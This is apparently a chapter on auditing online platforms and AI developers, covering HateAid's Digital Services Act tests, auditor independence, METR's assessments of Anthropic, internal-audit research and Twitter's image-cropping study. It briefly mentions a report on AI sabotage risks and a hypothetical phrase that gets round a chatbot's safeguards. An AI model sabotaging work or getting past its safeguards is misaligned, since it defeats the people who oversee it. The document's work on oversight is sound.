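HateAid says its results are not representative. It selected the content, some of it from people who had come to the organisation for help, and a few dozen items per platform per year are too few for precise comparisons. Lawyers, not courts, judged whether each item was illegal, and reasonable lawyers could disagree about some of the insults, particularly those aimed at politicians. These limitations are less likely to explain the decline at Facebook and Instagram, because HateAid found that comments similar to ones the platforms had removed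 in 2024 stayed online in 2025. Meta relaxed its own content rules in January 2025, but this did not change which content was illegal.

### Why the audits and the field test can disagree

In 2024, Facebook took more than seven days to decide half of HateAid's complaints. In 2025, it decided 94 per cent of them within Meta's own 72-hour limit. Over the same period, the share of complaints that succeeded at Facebook fell from 37.5 to 6 per cent, and Instagram upheld none in 2025. An auditor who tested only speed would have reported a large improvement and missed the fall in successful complaints.

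The two kinds of test can also draw on different reports. Platforms have one channel for reporting illegal content and another for reporting breaches of their own rules, and HateAid found that users could easily confuse them. The rights in Article 16 apply only to reports made through the first channel. If someone uses the second channel to report a death threat as "violence", the platform may not count the report as a notice, and an auditor who samples from the notices would then miss it. HateAid's staff knew which channel to use, so they may have got better results than an ordinary user would.

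HateAid had often received no decision from YouTube on its reports. In 2025, however, Google listed an EY recommendation for three of its other services about telling senders the decisions on their notices, but none on that duty for YouTube. EY's choice of notices might partly explain this. For the other three services, its finding concerned notices with enough information for Google to decide. YouTube often emailed HateAid to ask for further details, many of which were already in the report. If EY used the same restriction for YouTube, it could have excluded notices that YouTube considered incomplete, including some of the unanswered ones.

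BDO's and HateAid's accounts of X appear to conflict. BDO wanted to test how X dealt with outside dispute bodies but determined that no cases had been brought to them between 24 August 2024 and 30 June 2025. HateAid says it started bringing cases against X to those bodies in February 2025. The bodies may not have told X about HateAid's cases, or X may have counted only cases that ended in a decision, and HateAid had not received any decisions. An auditor could settle this by asking the dispute bodies for their records instead of relying on X's.

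X had the highest removal rate in HateAid's test, although its first audit was the most critical of any platform's. A platform can remove most illegal content and still fail to explain its decisions or assess the risks of its service. X decided 70 per cent of reports in under an hour, which made HateAid suspect that software was making many of the decisions and that X was not disclosing this, although the Act requires it to. The removal rate probably matters most to a person who wants an abusive post taken down. It doesn't show how often X removes lawful posts by mistake, because HateAid tested only content that it believed was illegal.

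### The reports of late 2026

According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), companies had not published all the reports from the third cycle by 1 December 2026, so it is too early to calculate shares of positive and negative conclusions. In the reports, most companies now compare their measures for protecting children online with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, but they give auditors an outside standard to test against besides the company's own definitions.

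The pornography site Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification. It argued that the checks would drive people to less safe sites and put adult users' privacy at risk. FTI Consulting, now its auditor, rejected this reasoning and found the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

FTI had judged the substance of Pornhub's decision, which Holznagel had found auditors reluctant to do. But FTI could not make Pornhub change that decision, and the second negative finding was no more binding than the first. Only the Commission can impose a penalty, which can reach 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

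### What ChatGPT's first audit will cover

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. About 159 million people in the EU use its search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The additional obligations that come with designation, including the yearly audit, apply from January 2027.

Judging by X's first audit, ChatGPT's is likely to be published by about April 2028. FTI audited X's first full year under the obligations, from August 2023 to August 2024, and finished within days of the end of that period. Companies then have three months to publish the report. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first audit would cover 2027 and be due around January 2028.

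The designation does not bring ChatGPT under Articles 16 and 20. Article 16 binds "providers of hosting services" and Article 20 binds "providers of online platforms". Neither mentions search engines, whereas the articles on risk assessment and risk reduction name very large search engines. Google's audits follow this reading. Auditors tested compliance with both articles for YouTube and Google Maps, but Google lists them among the obligations that auditors did not have to test for Google Search.

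The two articles could still apply to parts of ChatGPT because of what those parts do. The Act defines hosting as storing information that users provide, at their request, and an online platform as a hosting service that also spreads that information to the public. A feature that lets users publish their conversations or their own versions of the chatbot might meet both definitions. An answer that ChatGPT writes for one user fits them much less clearly, because the user did not provide it.

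An auditor could also examine complaint handling under the duty to reduce risks, which does apply to search engines. Article 35 lists the "speed and quality of processing notices" among what a company may need to improve, but OpenAI would first have to identify a risk that better handling of reports could reduce. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe ChatGPT as a hybrid service, since it often answers without searching the web, and they think there is a case for including the chat function in the risk assessment. If OpenAI limits the assessment to search and the auditor accepts that, the audit will give no assurance that anyone reads reports of dangerous answers from the chat function.

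## Who audits, what they may see and who controls the report

Like other companies audited under the Digital Services Act, OpenAI will choose and pay the firm that audits ChatGPT. It can change firms between audits, as X did. The law requires an independent auditor, but a firm can be legally separate from a company and still depend on it.

### Five questions about independence

To judge how independent an auditor is, a reader can ask who chose her, who pays her, who sets the scope of her work, who gives her access to the evidence, and who decides what she may publish.

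Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot team hires an accounting firm to audit how it handles harm reports. The team picks the firm and pays it from its own budget. It limits the audit to reports sent through the thumbs-down button, provides a spreadsheet instead of access to the inbox, and keeps the right to approve the final text. The firm is a third-party auditor by the usual definition, but the team being audited controls all five of these arrangements. The chain's own internal auditors could be more independent of the team on most of them.

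| Question | Firm hired by the chatbot team | Internal audit department | What a reader can ask to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The chatbot team | The board | The appointment letter, and the reasons for any change of auditor |
| Who pays? | The chatbot team | The chain, from a budget the team can't cut | The fee, and a list of the auditor's other work for the chain |
| Who sets the scope? | The chatbot team | The chief audit executive, with the board's approval | The audit plan, and any requests to narrow it |
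| Who grants access? | The chatbot team, file by file | The board, as a standing right | A log of requests, delays and refusals |
| Who decides what to publish? | The chatbot team | The board | The changes the chain asked for between draft and final report |

The internal auditors are independent of the chatbot team but not of the directors, who set their budget. If the directors themselves pushed for a hurried launch, the auditors would have to criticise them. The customer's daughter may also never see the report. An internal audit can therefore be weak evidence for her even when it is good evidence for the board.

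A regulator can require an audit without settling who chooses the auditor. A 2011 order from the US Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to undergo regular outside assessments of its privacy programme. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do them, so PwC was assessing its own client.

Public bodies can face pressure too. The US government's centre for AI safety is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) found that its staff were informally reporting to a White House office. The centre doesn't need to win clients, but this arrangement might make it easier for an administration to ask for a favourable finding about a company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from commercial and political influence. They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop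 for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry.

### In-house, shared and outsourced internal audit

A company that wants an internal audit function can employ all the auditors, hire an outside firm to do the whole job, or combine the two. In the combined version, which Gomez and colleagues call "co-sourced", an employee serves as chief audit executive and brings in outside specialists.

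In-house auditors keep sensitive information among fewer people, but outsiders have more reason to doubt their independence. Outsourcing the whole audit eases that concern but exposes more of the company's secrets. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, because the chief audit executive can decide how much each specialist sees. They distinguish four kinds of information: structural (such as an organisation chart), procedural (a description of how a control should work), operational (an incident record) and technical (a codebase). Technical information allows better assurance but does the most damage if it leaks.

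At the benefits department, for example, the chief audit executive could hire a specialist in screen readers to test the department's letters. The specialist would need some letters and complaints, but not the chatbot's security settings, which a staff auditor could examine. Someone would need to combine their findings, since neither auditor alone might notice that the department had fixed the chatbot but was still sending letters that screen readers couldn't read.

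Outsourcing an audit doesn't remove the financial pressure on the auditor, since an outside firm may worry about losing the contract just as an employee may worry about promotion. Gomez and colleagues also cite Jonas Schuett, who pointed out in 2024 that it is difficult to keep internal audit independent in fast-moving companies led by their founders. Reporting to the board instead of to managers protects the auditor less if a founder also dominates the board.

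### The access behind each assurance level

An independent auditor who sees very little can't support a confident conclusion. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels are meant to show readers how much an auditor saw and how much she took on trust. The evidence can include a model's inner workings, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

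An audit at the lowest level, AAL-1, takes a few weeks, relies largely on the company's own statements and mostly supports conclusions about a single system. An AAL-2 audit takes months and gives the auditor wider access, which lets them assess risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for developers of the most advanced AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet achievable. At both levels, the auditor would take less for granted and examine more of the company's systems and processes, and at AAL-4 they would also verify these continuously.

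Two pieces of work by METR, the non-profit evaluator, show how much access can vary even at one company. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access to the model. This level of access resembles AAL-1.

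The other assessment concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff inside the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The access and duration were closer to AAL-2, although METR was answering one question, not auditing the company's safety as a whole.

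The assurance levels describe how strong the evidence is, not how much of it the public can see. An auditor could spend months inside a company, reach a well-founded conclusion and still be unable to explain it to anyone outside.

### What happened when companies stopped choosing their auditors

The best-known test of auditor independence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private firms that measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which some plants kept this arrangement while others moved to a new one.

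Under the new arrangement, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a set fee from a central pool. Other technical staff went back to some of the plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors working under the old arrangement systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. Under the new arrangement, auditors reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that were breaking the limit. This better auditing also led the plants to reduce their pollution.

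An invented example shows why the two main changes, random assignment of auditors and repeat checks of their reports, might work together. An audit firm earns €100,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for five years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, it costs the firm €200,000 on average (0.4 × 5 × €100,000). If a false report has a 2 per cent chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the firm €2 million, the expected cost of lying is only €40,000. Random assignment removes the €200,000 cost of honesty, because the client can't drop the firm. Repeat checks that expose one false report in five raise the expected cost of lying to €400,000.

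Many auditors would report honestly even when it cost them money. The experiment didn't test auditors on AI, and it changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its main comparison how much each change contributed. A regulator that copied only the central payment might get a much smaller improvement.

The same conflict of interest exists in AI, because companies choose auditors who may want to be hired again. Central payment would be fairly easy to copy. Companies could pay into a fund according to their size, and a regulator could pay auditors from it. Random assignment would be harder, because few firms can audit an advanced AI developer and a company has legitimate reasons to reject one that also works for a rival. A regulator could instead take a list of qualified firms, remove those with a conflict of interest, and choose at random from the rest.

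Repeat checks suit some parts of an AI audit better than others. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney and compare the result with a numerical limit. Similarly, a second auditor of harm reports can take the same forty messages from the pharmacy chain and compare the dates again, provided that the chain has kept its records. Two auditors who disagree about whether a company has a good safety culture have no such measurement to settle the question.

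The fall in pollution may be the least transferable result, because Gujarat had legal limits and a regulator that could act on the readings. An honest finding that a chatbot company takes five weeks to read harm reports may have less effect if no rule forbids the delay.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names Accenture and SecureBio as evaluators. Among other criteria for independence, Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

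METR does well on the question of payment. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no money from Anthropic for the eleven-week assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR's *Updates* records that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive without Anthropic as a client. But it needed Anthropic's permission to do this assessment. An evaluator that doesn't need a company's fees may still hesitate to anger the company if it wants access again.

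The rules on publication were more restrictive. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the text. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any findings depended significantly on what it had removed. METR freely shared its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

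METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR disclosed that the hidden evidence mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But readers can't check how METR weighed the hidden evidence, which is a real loss because METR says much of it was open to several plausible interpretations.

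The same access let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. It considered "roughly two" a more informative description than "less than two".

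The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't simply false, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. Someone who read only the public version could not have noticed these omissions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

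METR could publish this disagreement, which counts in favour of the arrangement. In May, it had also published a review finding that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, although METR agreed with that conclusion on other evidence (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one. If it had published only the updated review, readers might never have learned how weak the first version of the report was.

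### The dispute over editorial control

A company that may only remove confidential information from a report has less control over it than one that may edit the text. For METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR drafted the summary for Anthropic's safety report, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR then approved the final text. METR could have refused to approve it, but readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed. In the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by contrast, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to a repost of METR's summary in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

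In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton then set conditions for evaluators working inside the two companies.

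Anthropic and OpenAI were less generous in private negotiations, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Two people familiar with the talks said the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals, and they discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone placed inside one company from working inside another at the same time.

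Both measures have drawbacks. An engineer may be less frank about a rushed launch if a colleague is listening to the interview. Banning evaluators from working at two companies at once protects secrets, but there are few qualified evaluators, and those who have seen only one company's practices will have less to compare them with.

Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). OpenAI's argument supports removing, for example, a paragraph about training methods, but a right to approve the whole report could also let a company stop an evaluator from publishing criticism that reveals no secrets.

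A company that can block reports can mislead readers without changing a word of any report. Suppose ten evaluators examine a company and four reach unfavourable conclusions. If the company blocks three of those four, readers see seven reports, only one of them unfavourable, and the share of unfavourable reports appears to be 14 per cent instead of 40. A public list of audits, with an entry added when each one starts, would at least show readers that three reports were missing.

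### Which secrets are worth keeping

Some information in an audit could hurt people if it became public. If an auditor found a phrase that gets round a chatbot's safeguards, publishing it before engineers fixed the fault would help attackers. The auditor's files also become a target. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. METR (2026) says its precautions include six levels of confidentiality and codenames for unreleased models.

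Security justifies leaving out the working details of an attack, and delaying some findings until the company has had time to fix the problems. The auditor and the company should agree on a publication date in advance, because otherwise the company may keep postponing it. Security doesn't justify hiding that the safeguard failed, how serious the failure was, or how long the company took to respond.

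People who reported harm have a strong claim to privacy. The blind woman at the benefits department may not want strangers to read about her disability and debts. The auditor can remove names and combine small groups, or ask permission before describing a recognisable case. If the woman wants to tell her story, the department shouldn't cite her privacy to stop her.

Employees who speak to the auditor also need some protection. A reviewer who says that her manager closes difficult cases without reading them may lose her job if the manager recognises her words. The auditor can leave out her name and confirm the claim from the log. If the team has only three people, the auditor may have to leave out the quotation too. The report should still include the finding that someone closed the cases unread, since the purpose of confidentiality is to get staff to reveal such things.

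Trade secrets are the hardest to deal with. A company can reasonably keep its training methods from competitors, and Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors may publish a shortened report while boards, executives and sometimes regulators get the full one. But Reuters' sources noted that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk. METR's assessment of Anthropic is an example, because evidence of how quickly a company is improving its AI bears on public safety and would also interest its rivals.

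In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that a trusted expert's conclusion can replace the evidence in such cases. Researchers have no settled way to measure the risk that people lose control of AI, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. In financial auditing, a reader who can't see the invoices at least knows roughly what the auditor did with them, but with a new kind of risk, other researchers need to see the evidence to judge whether the method is any good.

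Technology can protect some secrets during a test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which the auditing organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini model inside a secure computing environment. Google could not see AVERI's questions, and AVERI could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The method solved the problem of access but did not change who decided whether to publish the results.

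An outside reviewer can check whether a company's cuts to a public report are reasonable, as METR (2025) did for an Anthropic report on sabotage risks. METR saw non-public evidence, judged that Anthropic's public reasons for the cuts justified them on balance, and confirmed that the public version marked them accurately. Readers still had to trust METR, but they no longer had to rely on Anthropic's word alone.

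Audits of harm reports rarely raise such difficult questions. If the pharmacy chain's auditor writes that pharmacists missed the deadline for nine of forty reports because nobody covered the queue in August, she reveals no training method, helps no attacker and identifies no patient. The sentence may embarrass the chain, but that is not a reason to remove it.

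## Whether internal audits change what an organisation does

An auditor with good access and a secure budget can still write a report that nobody acts on. The pharmacy chain's internal auditors may work out why nobody covered the queue of harm reports in August, and the chain may still leave it uncovered the following August.

The case for internal audit assumes that auditors inside an organisation see things outsiders can't, that they report what they find without softening it, that their report reaches someone with the power to act, and that this person acts. An audit may do some good even if one of these assumptions is false, since staff who expect an audit tend to keep better records. But it is unlikely to correct a serious failure unless all four are true.

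Raji and colleagues argue that internal auditors can find faults in an AI system early enough for the company to abandon the product. Outside auditors often see only what a model produces, because companies protect training data and unfinished versions as trade secrets. Employees can examine both and trace a fault to the step that caused it. Gomez and colleagues describe Jonas Schuett as among the first to argue, in 2024, that internal audit could cover organisational risks that tests of a model miss. Schuett also expected audits to clash with fast release schedules and to need rare technical skills.

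Raji and colleagues find encouraging examples in other industries. Commercial aviation has about one accident for every two million flights, and makers of medical devices keep a file on how they designed, tested and changed each product. Surveys of tax auditing suggest that companies are more willing to accept the result and pay if the auditors follow a fixed, tested method. However, airlines and device makers answer to regulators, and a tax office can force a company to pay, while an internal auditor who criticises a chatbot usually has no such backing.

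### What studies of other industries found

*Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2013) examined 617 companies between 2000 and 2009. It used a survey by the Institute of Internal Auditors to score each company's audit department on factors including its size, its auditors' experience, training and certification, and its relationship with the board's audit committee. It also looked for signs of misconduct by executives, such as US enforcement actions for fraud or bribery and settled shareholder lawsuits.

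Companies with better audit departments had less misconduct. If a department scored one standard deviation above average, which is better than roughly five in six departments, the chance of misconduct in a given year was 2.3 percentage points lower, a reduction of about a quarter from the overall rate of 9.9 per cent. Ege's full dissertation gives a reduction of 0.5 points from a base of 1.6 per cent, which is similar in relative terms at about 30 per cent. Its base rate is probably lower because it is for a company that is average in every other respect.

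Ege also examined auditors' competence and objectivity separately, and found that competence was associated with less misconduct but objectivity was not. Independence may still matter, because a survey may record a reporting line that exists only on paper. Ege quotes a member of one company's audit committee who said that the head of internal audit "technically" reported to the committee's chair, but added, "In reality, he reports to the CEO."

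The study can't show that good auditors caused the lower rate of misconduct, because a conscientious board may hire both skilled auditors and honest executives. Ege controlled for differences in the quality of boards, audit committees and outside auditors, but such measures capture conscientiousness only roughly. He could count only the misconduct that authorities or shareholders pursued. Skilled auditors might help a company correct a problem before outsiders notice, which would make the company look more honest than it was.

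To reduce the doubt about cause and effect, Ege looked at what companies did after their misconduct came to light. The companies hired more experienced and better-qualified auditors, which suggests that their boards expected competent auditors to help. The boards may also have wanted to satisfy the authorities. After the drug company Amgen illegally marketed two medicines, for example, it agreed with a government inspector to set up an audit programme staffed by competent auditors.

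*Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?* (Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues, 2020) matched internally audited business units with similar unaudited units of the same company, so differences between companies could not explain the result. The heads of audited units reported a larger fall in risk and a larger improvement in performance. The difference was greater at companies whose audit departments had undergone a quality review, and at those that used internal audit to train future managers.

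Their weakness is that the managers rated their own units. In an invented example, the pharmacy chain audits its northern complaints team but not its southern one. Before the audit, both managers rated their team's risk at 7 out of 10. A year later, the northern manager rates it at 5 and the southern manager at 6, so the audit appears to have reduced risk by an extra point. The northern manager may have fixed the rota, but he may also feel reassured because auditors went through his files, or want to look as if he took their advice. Customers are no safer if his pharmacists still miss the deadline for nine reports in forty, as they did before the audit.

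Neither study was about AI. Together they make it plausible that competent internal auditors reduce some kinds of wrongdoing, mostly where the law already forbids it and prosecutors or shareholders may act. A company that is slow to answer people harmed by its chatbot often faces no threat of prosecution or shareholder action.

### Pressure to change a finding

Internal auditors often face pressure to omit or change findings. Larry Rittenberg and Patricia Miller surveyed about 500 heads of internal audit in North America (Wisconsin School of Business, *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings*, 2015). Nearly 55 per cent said someone had directed them at least once to omit or change an important finding, and 49 per cent said someone had told them not to audit a high-risk area. Almost a third said they had been ordered to audit a low-risk area so that an executive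 could investigate or retaliate against somebody.

These figures count even a single incident in a long career, and an order to change a finding doesn't prove that the auditor obeyed. Still, an order not to examine something is especially hard to detect. If an auditor deletes a paragraph, an earlier draft may survive, but if she never opens the complaints inbox, she won't have written anything about the complaints in the first place.

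*CFO* reports that 87 per cent of the audit heads who had felt pressure named the chief executive, the finance chief or the head of operations as a source. Another source, named by 18 per cent, was the board or its audit committee, which is supposed to protect auditors from pressure. Some staff auditors said the pressure came from inside their own department, so colleagues can soften a finding before the head of audit reads it.

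Executives can also weaken an audit department by cutting its staff or budget, which Rittenberg and Miller list among the subtler forms of pressure. According to the Internal Audit Foundation (2026), the share of North American audit departments reporting budget cuts rose from 11 per cent in 2024 to 19 per cent in 2025. Many of these cuts were probably ordinary savings, but an outsider would struggle to distinguish those from pressure. An audit committee should therefore ask which planned audits the department dropped because of the cuts.

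### Twitter's study of its cropping software

One well-documented case in AI began with a public complaint about Twitter's automatic photo cropping, introduced in 2018. The software estimated which point in a picture people would look at first and centred the preview there. In September 2020, Madland posted a tweet whose preview left out his Black colleague. Other users then complained that the software favoured white faces or showed women's bodies instead of their heads.

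Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes how the company tested its image-cropping software before adopting it. Staff put two faces in one image, recorded which one the software selected, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of demographic groups. They found no racial or gender bias. The company admitted that it should have published the tests and done more to anticipate the harm.

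Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra ran a larger version of the test in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). All three worked at Twitter, two of them in its machine-learning ethics team. They drew 10,000 pairs of celebrity photos for each comparison. The percentages in the middle column come from Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), and software with no preference would score 50. The last column gives estimates of how often a test with only 200 pairs would have detected a preference of that size with statistical significance.

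| Comparison | How often the software chose the favoured group | Chance that 200 pairs would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Women over men | 58% | about 59% |
| White people over Black people | 54% | about 18% |
| White women over Black women | 57% | about 47% |
| White men over Black men | 52% | about 7% |

Twitter's original test may therefore have been too small to detect the racial preference. Different photos could also explain why it found none. When a Twitter user tried 92 pairs of faces on a plain white background, the software favoured Black people. Yee and colleagues suspect that the software responds to contrast, because light skin stands out against the dark backgrounds common in their celebrity photos. When they scored each photo separately instead of placing two side by side, the preference for white men over Black men reversed.

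Twitter's experience suggests that access to a model is not enough to find its faults. Staff could run any test they liked on the model, but they missed a pattern that users noticed in their own feeds. Access became more useful once staff knew what to look for. Yee and colleagues could then show, for instance, that always choosing the single highest-scoring point turned tiny differences between two faces into a consistent preference for one of them.

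The study did not support every complaint. In samples of 100 photos of men and 100 of women, the software cropped away from the head in at most three photos per group, usually towards something like the number on a sports shirt. Because the samples are small, the true rate could be as high as 8 per cent.

Yee and colleagues then questioned the criterion they had used, because software that chose Black and white people equally often would still decide who appeared in the preview, and the person posting the photo would have no say. They recommended removing this kind of cropping instead of adjusting it. In May 2021, Twitter published the study and announced that its mobile apps now showed photos of standard proportions in full, with an accurate preview before posting. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) reported in September that the company was still working on the change for its website.

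It is harder to say how much the study contributed. Twitter promised to rely less on automatic cropping on 1 October 2020, while its new analysis was still under way, and began testing uncropped photos in March 2021, two months before publication. The investigation took four months, so early results may have influenced the March test, but the public outcry had already pushed Twitter towards less automatic cropping. The study's clearest contribution was to give Twitter a reason to let users decide how their photos appeared. Without it, engineers might have retrained the software until the percentages looked equal.

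### Inviting outsiders to find more

Yee acknowledged to Tech Brew that the study was limited, partly because it reduced race to Black and white. The code was already public, and in the summer of 2021 the ethics team offered five prizes of $500 to $3,500 for finding other harms in it, giving entrants about a week. The winner showed that the software was more likely to select young, slim and light-skinned faces. Others found that it rarely selected people in wheelchairs and was more likely to select English text than Arabic in memes.

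Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team, presented the results at a hacking conference, according to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*. Twitter also planned to use the contest's scoring system in its own risk assessments, according to its *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*. That would have outlasted the bad headlines, since it could have affected software that nobody had complained about yet.

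The scoring system gave more points for harms that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, told Tech Brew that this discouraged work on harms to small groups such as trans people. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* criticises Twitter for opening a relatively unimportant algorithm, which users could already test by posting pictures. Opening the software that ranks posts or matches people with adverts would have revealed more, and might have been more damaging to the company.

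The ethics team succeeded under favourable conditions. Thousands of people had seen the problem, anyone could check the findings, and users liked the uncropped photos. Twitter's chief technology officer, Parag Agrawal, also approved the contest, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, backed it. The organisers helped to clear delays over legal, security or budget questions by reminding colleagues that Agrawal supported the project.

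The team built tools as well as examining systems, and the cropping study's third author came from a group that improves Twitter's models, so the team was not an internal audit department in the profession's sense. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' test, it would probably belong to the second line. Its skill and access to executives seem to have mattered more than formal independence. That fits Ege's finding about competence, although a single case can't confirm it.

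### Why the team did not last

About a week after Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in late October 2022, the company dismissed all but one member of its ethics team, according to a former member quoted by Gizmodo (2022). The company was preparing to cut around half its staff, so the dismissals were not necessarily a judgement on the team's findings. Chowdhury suspected that prejudice played a part. She told Wired, in remarks republished by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), that there was "a lot of ideology and misunderstanding" about ethics teams, whose work she regards as scientific.

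Other companies made similar choices to save money. Fortune (2023) reported that AI ethics teams were among the first that technology companies cut, although Google disputed a report about its own teams and said it was still investing in them. Ethics teams are easy to cut because they often succeed by preventing harm, which is hard to see.

Twitter's team was effective because a few executives supported it, and it lost that protection when they left. A budget guaranteed by the board would have been safer, but a new owner can also replace the board. A legal duty is harder for an owner to remove. The Digital Services Act still requires X, as Twitter is now called, to pay for an outside audit every year.

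### When leaders know and do not act

In September 2025, two former Meta researchers told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed their work on children's safety. One of them, Jason Sattizahn, accused Meta of choosing to "ignore the problems they created and bury evidence of users' negative experiences" (Bloomberg Government, *Meta ‘Consistently’ Ignores Child Safety, Whistleblowers Testify*, 2025).

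These allegations describe two possible failures. If managers buried the evidence, the people who could have acted may never have received an honest report. If executives read the evidence and ignored it, the research had worked as intended until it was time to act on it. An auditor could tell these failures apart by finding out which drafts existed, who received each one and what they decided. The remedies also differ, because protecting researchers from their managers would not help if the chief executive already knew.

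Research can also end after it produces unwelcome results. Tech Brew reports that Facebook shut down research into whether its news feed polarised people, and that Google dismissed Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its AI ethics work, after they studied the risks of large language models. Google disputes that their research was the reason. Gebru and Mitchell had proposed internal audits with Raji and others about a year earlier.

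The weakest of the four premises is that the person with power will act. Companies can give auditors passwords to improve access, protect their jobs to reduce pressure, and send every report to the board, but none of this obliges an executive to delay a profitable product. OpenAI's staff were free to say that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o felt wrong, and some did, but the company launched it because the trial users liked it.

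Acting on more of what auditors report can fix more problems than giving auditors better access. Suppose a company has 100 serious problems. Its auditors find 80 and honestly report 70 of them. Sixty of those reports reach someone with authority, who fixes 25 of the problems. If better access let the auditors find 90 problems, and the same proportions were reported, passed on and fixed, the company would fix about 28. If the auditors still found 80, but the person with authority acted on 60 per cent of the reports they received, the company would fix 36.

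Inaction also makes it harder to find and report problems. An engineer who has seen managers ignore earlier warnings has less reason to give the auditor another. Executives who don't intend to fix a problem have a reason to keep it out of the report, because a written warning could embarrass them later. Some of the pressure that Rittenberg and Miller found may therefore result from unwillingness to act.

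Executives sometimes have good grounds for rejecting a recommendation. The auditor may have misunderstood the system, or the repair may cause a worse fault. A useful safeguard is to require the executive to write down the reason, name who accepts the risk, and set a review date. The auditor can then check whether the reason still holds. If the pharmacy chain refuses to hire cover staff for August because it received few harm reports last summer, that decision should lapse once the number of reports doubles.

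### Changing the rule instead of the conduct

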